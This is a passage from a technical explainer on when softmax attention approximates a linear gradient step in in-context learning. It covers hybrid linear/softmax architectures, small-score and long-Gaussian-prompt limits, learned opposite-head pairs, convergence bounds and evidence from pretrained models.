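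Later models have kept this mixture. The largest version of Qwen3.5 has 45 Gated DeltaNet layers and 15 softmax layers, according to Raschka's *Gated Attention*, and LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reports that the same combination continued through Qwen3.8. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, has 69 KDA layers and 24 softmax layers. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* explains that in its successor, K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, Moonshot replaced the 24 softmax layers with a sparse version but kept the KDA layers.

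Newer variants of the delta rule also omit the denominator. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) uses separate gates for erasing old content and writing new content. If each gate were a single number, b for erasing and w for writing, the update would be a gradient step of size b toward the target (w/b) v instead of v.

About a quarter of the attention layers in these models still use softmax. Zhang and colleagues kept them because layers with a fixed-size memory have trouble retrieving specific items from a long text. During in-context learning, a model that has to find one relevant demonstration among many may therefore rely mostly on the softmax layers, which keep the denominator.

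## When softmax attention comes close to a linear gradient step

The softmax layers that remain in these models never match a gradient step exactly, but they can approximate one. The softmax output is almost linear in the query when all the scores are small. It is also almost linear when the prompt is very long and its tokens follow a Gaussian distribution, even if the scores are not small.

### Small scores

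Suppose a query attends to L tokens and every score s_i = k_i·q is close to zero. Then exp(s_i) is about 1 + s_i, and the denominator is about L (1 + s̄), where s̄ is the mean score. Dividing by 1 + s̄ is nearly the same as multiplying by 1 − s̄. If we ignore products of two scores, the softmax weight of token i is

exp(s_i) / Z(q) ≈ (1/L) (1 + s_i − s̄)

Multiplying by the values and adding gives

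softmax attention(q) ≈ v̄ + (1/L) Σ_i v_i ((k_i − k̄)·q)

where v̄ is the mean value and k̄ the mean key. The second term is linear attention with two changes, both of which come from the denominator. The sum is divided by the number of tokens, and every key loses the mean key, as it must, since softmax attention ignores a shift of all the keys.

This term is a debiased gradient step, meaning one computed after subtracting the mean of the inputs. The matrix (1/L) Σ_i v_i ⊗ (k_i − k̄) is the same for every query. Tokens still affect one another's contributions, but only through L and k̄, which do not depend on the query.

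In the three-token example, the mean key is 1/3 and the mean value is 1, and the formula gives 1 + 0.667q. At q = 0.1, this is 1.067, and the true softmax output is 1.064. At q = 1, the two values are 1.667 and 1.405, so scores of size 1 are already too large for the approximation to be accurate. The formula also explains why removing the demonstration with value 0 made the two-head layer in the earlier example output zero. Both remaining keys equal the mean key, so the linear term is zero.

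Demonstrations still displace the zero-shot output in this regime, but the displacement is nearly the same for every query when all the exponential weights are close to 1. The demonstration share λ(q) is then close to the demonstrations' share of the tokens, which is 2/3 in the example.

The remaining term is the mean value v̄, which no weight matrix acting on q could produce. Subtracting a second head with scores −s_i, as in the two-head layers of von Oswald and colleagues, cancels this term and doubles the linear one.

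The subtraction also removes every term with an even power of the scores, because reversing the sign of all the scores reverses the sign of the difference. The relative error therefore shrinks with the square of the scores. With scores of 0.1 kq and −0.1 kq in the three-token example, the difference between the heads deviates from linearity by 0.2% at q = 1 and 0.9% at q = 2.

### What trained heads learn

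Training produces such pairs on its own. In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, He, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained single softmax layers from random weights on linear regression with five-dimensional normal inputs, 40 demonstrations and label noise of variance σ² = 0.1. The query did not attend to itself, so there was no zero-shot output to displace.

Two numbers describe each trained head, ω and μ. The head multiplies the dot product of a demonstration's input and the query input by ω to get the score, and multiplies its average of the labels by μ.

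| | ω | μ | Typical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head | 0.52 | 1.42 | 1.2 |
| Two heads | 0.13 and −0.13 | 3.50 and −3.50 | 0.3 |

One run with four heads ended with a positive head, two negative heads that together acted as one, and a head that had no effect. The resulting predictor was the same as with two heads.

He and colleagues explain the pattern with an approximation to the training loss. The inputs average zero, so the mean label carries no information about the query and only adds noise. The loss therefore penalizes the sum of the μ's, which pushes that sum to zero. Once the mean label cancels, smaller scores always lower the approximate loss, provided μ grows to compensate, so the loss is lowest in the limit where ω goes to zero. Training stopped at ω = 0.13 because the loss is almost flat in that direction. The exact stopping point depends on details such as the learning rate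 and the number of steps.

They also prove an error bound. If the heads use scores ±γ x_i·x and output weights ±η/(2γ), then with high probability the prediction differs from a debiased gradient step with learning rate η by at most the order of γ d √(1 + σ²), ignoring logarithmic factors. The theorem requires enough demonstrations and a γ below roughly 1/√d. At the trained values, γ d is about 0.65 before constants, so the bound alone would not establish a close match. The symmetry argument above gives an error that shrinks faster, as γ². In the experiments, the two-head layer's prediction error was nearly indistinguishable from that of a gradient step.

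The learned step size is also close to the theoretical optimum. For small scores, the learned step size is 2ωμ, which is 0.887 when computed from the unrounded weights. The optimum is 1 / (1 + (1 + σ²) d/L), which is 0.879 here.

The best possible algorithm for this task is ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty, not one gradient step. The theorem of He and colleagues implies that the gradient step's error is at most about 2.1 times the optimal error for large problems with the same noise and the same ratio of dimensions to demonstrations.

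These results are better than those of von Oswald and colleagues, whose two-head layers had trouble matching gradient descent. This is probably partly because they used only ten demonstrations with ten-dimensional inputs. Subtracting the mean removes about a tenth of the variance of ten keys but only a fortieth for 40 keys, so with fewer keys a debiased step differs more from an ordinary one. He and colleagues also show that 2H softmax heads can approximate any linear attention layer with H heads, again assuming the tokens average zero.

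They then replaced the exponential with other functions and kept the division. Pairs of opposite heads appeared every time:

| Function of the score s | Step size inferred from the weights |
|---|---|
| exp(s) | 0.887 |
| 1 + Cs, three values of C | 0.879 to 0.881 |
| 1 + tanh(s) | 1.004 |
| (1 + Cs)², three values of C | 1.012 to 1.013 |

He et al. take the similar step sizes as a sign that all these layers learned the same predictor. That is broadly right, but the last two rows are about 14% above the others. For the squared function, the denominator accounts for most of the gap. On a long prompt, the average of (1 + Cs)² is 1 plus C² times the variance of the scores. With C = 1 and the learned weights, this is about 1.11 for a query of average length, so the layer's real step size is about 0.92. It is smaller for longer queries. So even at these small scores, a denominator can make the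 step depend on the query.

With the exponential, the denominator also grows with the query. But when the inputs are normally distributed, the numerator grows by exactly the same factor, so the inferred step size needs no such correction.

### Long prompts of normally distributed tokens

Let the keys be independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance matrix Γ. As the prompt gets longer, sums over tokens divided by L approach averages over this distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−½ k·Γ⁻¹k). Softmax attention multiplies the density by exp(k·q). Completing the square in the exponent gives

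k·q − ½ k·Γ⁻¹k = −½ (k − Γq)·Γ⁻¹(k − Γq) + ½ q·Γq

The first term on the right is the exponent of the same normal distribution with its mean moved from 0 to Γq. The second term does not contain k, so it multiplies everything by exp(½ q·Γq). If each value is a fixed matrix A times its key, then

numerator / L → AΓq exp(½ q·Γq)

Z(q) / L → exp(½ q·Γq)

softmax attention(q) → AΓq

The output is a fixed matrix times the query, and the derivation does not assume small scores. The matrix AΓ is the limit of (1/L) Σ_i v_i ⊗ k_i, so softmax attention agrees with normalized linear attention, and therefore with a gradient step from zero weights.

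The simplest case has one-dimensional keys with variance 1 and values equal to the keys:

| | q = 1 | q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights, divided only by L | 1.65 | 14.78 |
| Denominator, divided by L | 1.65 | 7.39 |
| Softmax attention | 1 | 2 |

The exponential alone makes the output far from linear, and dividing by the denominator corrects this. Keeping the exponential but dropping the denominator would therefore take the output further from a gradient step in this case.

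In *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, Boursier and Boyer build their theory on a more general version of this result, a lemma of Castin and colleagues that allows any mean m. The softmax output is then the mean value plus a matrix times the query. That matrix contains the covariance Γ where linear attention has Γ + m ⊗ m. The two agree only when the tokens have mean zero, because softmax subtracts the mean key and linear attention does not.

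The formula for small scores has the same form. In both regimes,

softmax attention(q) ≈ mean value + (covariance of values and keys) q

In the expansion of softmax attention in powers of q, the coefficients after the linear term are higher cumulants, which measure skewness, heavy tails and other departures from a normal distribution. These terms are negligible when the scores are small, and they are all zero when the distribution is normal.

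An ordinary gradient step solves the regression task only if the inputs vary equally in all directions. If the true function is x ↦ w·x and the prompt is long, with normally distributed inputs of covariance Γ, the step predicts w·Γx, which is wrong unless Γ is the identity. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, prove that a linear attention layer can learn to correct this by building an approximate inverse of Γ into its weights (preconditioning). He et al. found the same correction in two-head softmax layers trained on correlated inputs. The learned matrix was close to the inverse covariance, with the small deviations expected for a prompt of only 40 demonstrations.

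The correction fits only the covariance the layer was trained on. Zhang and colleagues show that linear layers fail when the covariance changes at test time. By the formula above, a single softmax layer with the same kind of correction would fail in the same way on long normal prompts. Larger nonlinear transformers did better in their experiments, which suggests that they do more than one preconditioned gradient step.

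### What happens without normal tokens

A long prompt is not enough. Take only the two demonstrations of the three-token example, with keys 1 and −1 and values 2 and 0. Their softmax average is

2 exp(q) / (exp(q) + exp(−q)) = 1 + tanh(q)

The keys have mean 0 and variance 1, and each value is 1 plus its key. If the keys were normally distributed with the same mean and variance, and each value were still 1 plus its key, softmax attention would output 1 + q for a query q.

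| | q = 0.1 | q = 1 | q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys, 1 and −1 | 1.0997 | 1.762 | 1.964 |
| Normal keys, long prompt | 1.1 | 2 | 3 |

Repeating the two demonstrations a million times would leave the first row unchanged. Both cases have an infinite-prompt limit, but the limit is linear only for the normal keys. The rows agree at q = 0.1 because the scores are small, and the linear approximation for small scores does not require the keys to have a particular distribution.

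Even with normal keys, softmax attention can differ from linear attention when the values are not linear in the keys. Suppose the keys are standard normal and each value is a label, 1 for a positive key and −1 for a negative one. The exponential weights shift the distribution of keys by q, so the output is the average label under a normal distribution centered at q. This average is 0.68 at q = 1 and 0.95 at q = 2, and it never exceeds 1. Normalized linear attention gives 0.80 and 1.60. For a fixed task, inputs and targets can be jointly normal in regression but not in classification. This is one reason to expect softmax and linear attention to differ more in classification, even on very long prompts.

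### How long a prompt has to be

Boursier and Boyer bound the difference between a softmax layer with L tokens and the same layer with infinitely many. Their bound holds for any sub-Gaussian distribution, meaning one whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution of scale σ. The average squared difference is at most of order ln(L) / L^(c/σ²), where c depends on the dimension and the weight matrices.

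The bound shrinks slowly as tokens are added because the exponent falls as σ grows. If the exponent were 1 at σ = 1, it would be 1/4 at σ = 2. Ignoring the logarithm, reducing the bound tenfold would then take 10,000 times as many tokens instead of ten times as many.

The cause is that large scores concentrate the weight on a few tokens. For normally distributed scores with variance s², the sum of the squared softmax weights is about exp(s²)/L on a long prompt. An average over n equally weighted tokens would have a sum of 1/n, so softmax attention averages over effectively L exp(−s²) tokens:

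| Standard deviation of the scores | Effective number of tokens out of 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91,000 |
| 1 | 37,000 |
| 2 | 1,800 |
| 3 | 12 |

In the last row, the prompt is long, but the output depends mostly on a dozen tokens. For large queries, the linear rule's output can also exceed every key in the prompt. In the one-dimensional case with values equal to keys, the linear rule gives 4 at q = 4, but the largest of 1,000 standard normal keys is typically about 3.2. Softmax attention outputs a weighted average of the keys, so it cannot exceed the largest one.

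*Token Sample Complexity of Attention* (Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues, 2025) studies the same convergence when queries, keys and values all come from the same tokens. For queries within a fixed radius, it proves that the error falls as 1/√n with n tokens, the usual rate for averages, but the constant in front grows exponentially with the square of that radius. For overall statistics of the layer's output, it proves a rate of n^(−β) with β below 1/2, and constants that grow much more slowly.

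The exponent β depends on a quantity called the attention horizon, which is roughly the largest score that two tokens of typical size can have. As the horizon grows without limit, softmax attention approaches selecting only the token with the highest score, and for normally distributed tokens the error then falls only as 1/√(ln n). At that rate, halving the error of a 1,000-token prompt would require a prompt of a trillion tokens.

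### When linear attention wins and when softmax does

Boursier and Boyer use the infinite-prompt limit to transfer training results from linear attention to softmax. They prove that the gradients of a softmax layer also converge as prompts get longer. Under mild conditions, a layer trained on long enough prompts therefore ends with at most slightly more error than one trained on infinite prompts. For linear regression with normal inputs, the infinite-prompt layer follows the training path that Zhang and colleagues analyzed for linear attention, which ends at the best possible predictor. The theorem covers correlated inputs but does not give the required prompt length.

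Their experiments used essentially the same data as He and colleagues, and linear attention outperformed softmax by a margin that shrank as prompts grew longer. Training with linear attention failed for some random initializations, and they reran it with other seeds, so the comparison includes only successful runs.

He et al. report the opposite, an advantage for softmax attention. They trained softmax and linear attention layers on 40 demonstrations and tested them on 10 to 100. As the number of demonstrations grew beyond 40, the error of the softmax layers kept falling, while the error of the linear layers began to rise.

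The two findings are compatible because the experiments treat prompt length differently. Boursier and Boyer tested each layer at its training length. In the other experiment, the linear layer's weights included a fixed factor of 1/40. With 100 demonstrations, the sum is 2.5 times as large as with 40, so a step size of 0.88 becomes 2.2 and the layer overshoots. The softmax denominator grows with the prompt, so softmax attention's step size hardly changes.

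The fixed factor, rather than the linear scores, therefore causes the rising error. Zhang and colleagues divide linear attention by the length of the current prompt and prove that, after training on prompts of length N, the error on prompts of length M is of order 1/M + 1/N². The error falls as M grows until the 1/N² term dominates. That term remains because the learned step size suits the training length. In the setting of He and colleagues, the optimal step size is 0.88 for 40 demonstrations and 0.95 for 100. A token count is enough to generalize to longer prompts, and the softmax denominator contains such a count.

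The number of heads explains why softmax does worse at equal lengths. Boursier and Boyer used one softmax head, which cannot cancel the mean label. If its scores are small, noise in the mean label overwhelms the signal, but larger scores make it average over fewer demonstrations. *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (2024) derives the best compromise, ω = 1/√d, which gives scores a standard deviation of about 1. One head trained by He and colleagues reached ω = 0.52, close to the derived value of 0.45.

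Their approximate loss puts a price on the compromise. With two opposite heads and very small scores, the error above the label noise is c/(1 + c), where c = (1 + σ²) d/L. With the best single head, c is e ≈ 2.72 times as large, so one head needs 2.72 times as many demonstrations to reach the same accuracy. For d = 5 and σ² = 0.1:

| Training and test length | One softmax head | Two opposite heads | Difference |
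|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.272 | 0.121 | 0.151 |
| 100 | 0.130 | 0.052 | 0.078 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.009 |

Linear attention behaves much like the pair of heads on this task, so the last column reproduces the narrowing gap that Boursier and Boyer observed.

It also settles an apparent disagreement about what one softmax head computes. He et al. describe the head as a nonparametric kernel predictor, because it is the Nadaraya-Watson estimator for input vectors of equal length, and contrast it with the gradient step that two heads perform. Boursier and Boyer say that softmax attention becomes linear. Both descriptions are right for long prompts with normally distributed inputs. The kernel average converges to ωμ times the correct answer w·x, and ωμ approaches 1 for the best μ. The single head reaches the same linear function as the gradient step but needs more demonstrations.

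### Gradient descent with very large scores

Softmax attention can also carry out gradient descent in the opposite regime, where nearly all the attention weight falls on one token. *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a multi-head softmax layer with a linear layer attached to each head can approximate one gradient step as closely as desired. Each token contains an input x_i, its target y_i and the current weights w, and the layer replaces w with the updated weights. The result holds for bounded inputs and any loss function of w·x_i and y_i that has a continuous derivative.

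Each head computes a function that is linear between two limits, a and b, and constant outside them. The linear layer places p evenly spaced numbers between a and b among the keys and values. Softmax then selects the number nearest to the linear function's output, with an error of at most (b − a)/p plus a small amount because the selection is imperfect. A sum of enough such functions approximates the derivative of the loss on each example, and adding over the examples gives the gradient.

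Softmax picks out a single key only when that key's score is far above the others. With 1,000 keys, a lead of 11.5 over every other score guarantees the top key at least about 99% of the weight. With gaps this large, the approximation exp(s) ≈ 1 + s is too inaccurate to use.

The updated weights can be applied to any later query, so this is gradient descent in the full sense. But the construction uses the softmax weights to look up numbers in a table it has put into the prompt, rather than to measure how similar a demonstration is to the query. The theorem therefore shows that a transformer with softmax attention can do gradient descent, but it does not make it more plausible that ordinary attention to demonstrations is a gradient step. It also proves only that suitable transformer weights exist, and leaves open whether training finds them.

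### How close language models come

Evidence from pretrained models mostly suggests that the scores are not small. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the exponential with a linear function, the model stopped working, but the change would have had little effect if the scores in every head were small. Small scores would also give all tokens similar weights, so discarding the lower half of the weights would have removed about half of each average, yet doing so caused almost no harm. Neither result rules out small scores in individual heads, because both tests altered the whole model.

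Attention sinks fit neither regime. A token that takes most of the weight has a score far above the rest, and no normal distribution of the other keys would predict its key. A sink with value 0 can still help by holding the denominator nearly constant. The other tokens' weights would then be almost linear in their scores, but only if those scores also differed little from one another in the same head.

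Trained language models don't seem any closer to the long-prompt regime. Bohbot and colleagues found that on long texts, attention in BERT and BigBird, two older models, approached its many-token limit more slowly than 1/√n. They also finetuned BigBird to classify scientific papers and then let each query attend to a random sample of the keys. With a quarter of the keys, the model recovered most of its accuracy, and doubling that number added little. Where the attention horizon was large, the model needed more keys to match its original predictions.

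This experiment concerns convergence to the limit and doesn't test whether the limit is linear. Tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, and their keys may cluster by meaning or grammatical role. Two tight clusters at 1 and −1 would give nearly the same tanh curve as two single keys, however long the text. Prompts also contain far fewer demonstrations than the theory requires. Each demonstration can span many tokens, but neighboring tokens are far from independent draws.

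Pairs of opposite heads could in principle make parts of a language model behave more like a gradient step, but they may be hard to recognize. When He and colleagues trained three heads on two regression tasks at once, one head acted as the positive head for one task and the negative head for the other. The layer as a whole still approximated a separate debiased gradient step for each task. Anyone looking for gradient steps in a language model would therefore have to examine the combined output of several heads and check whether it stays linear as the query changes.
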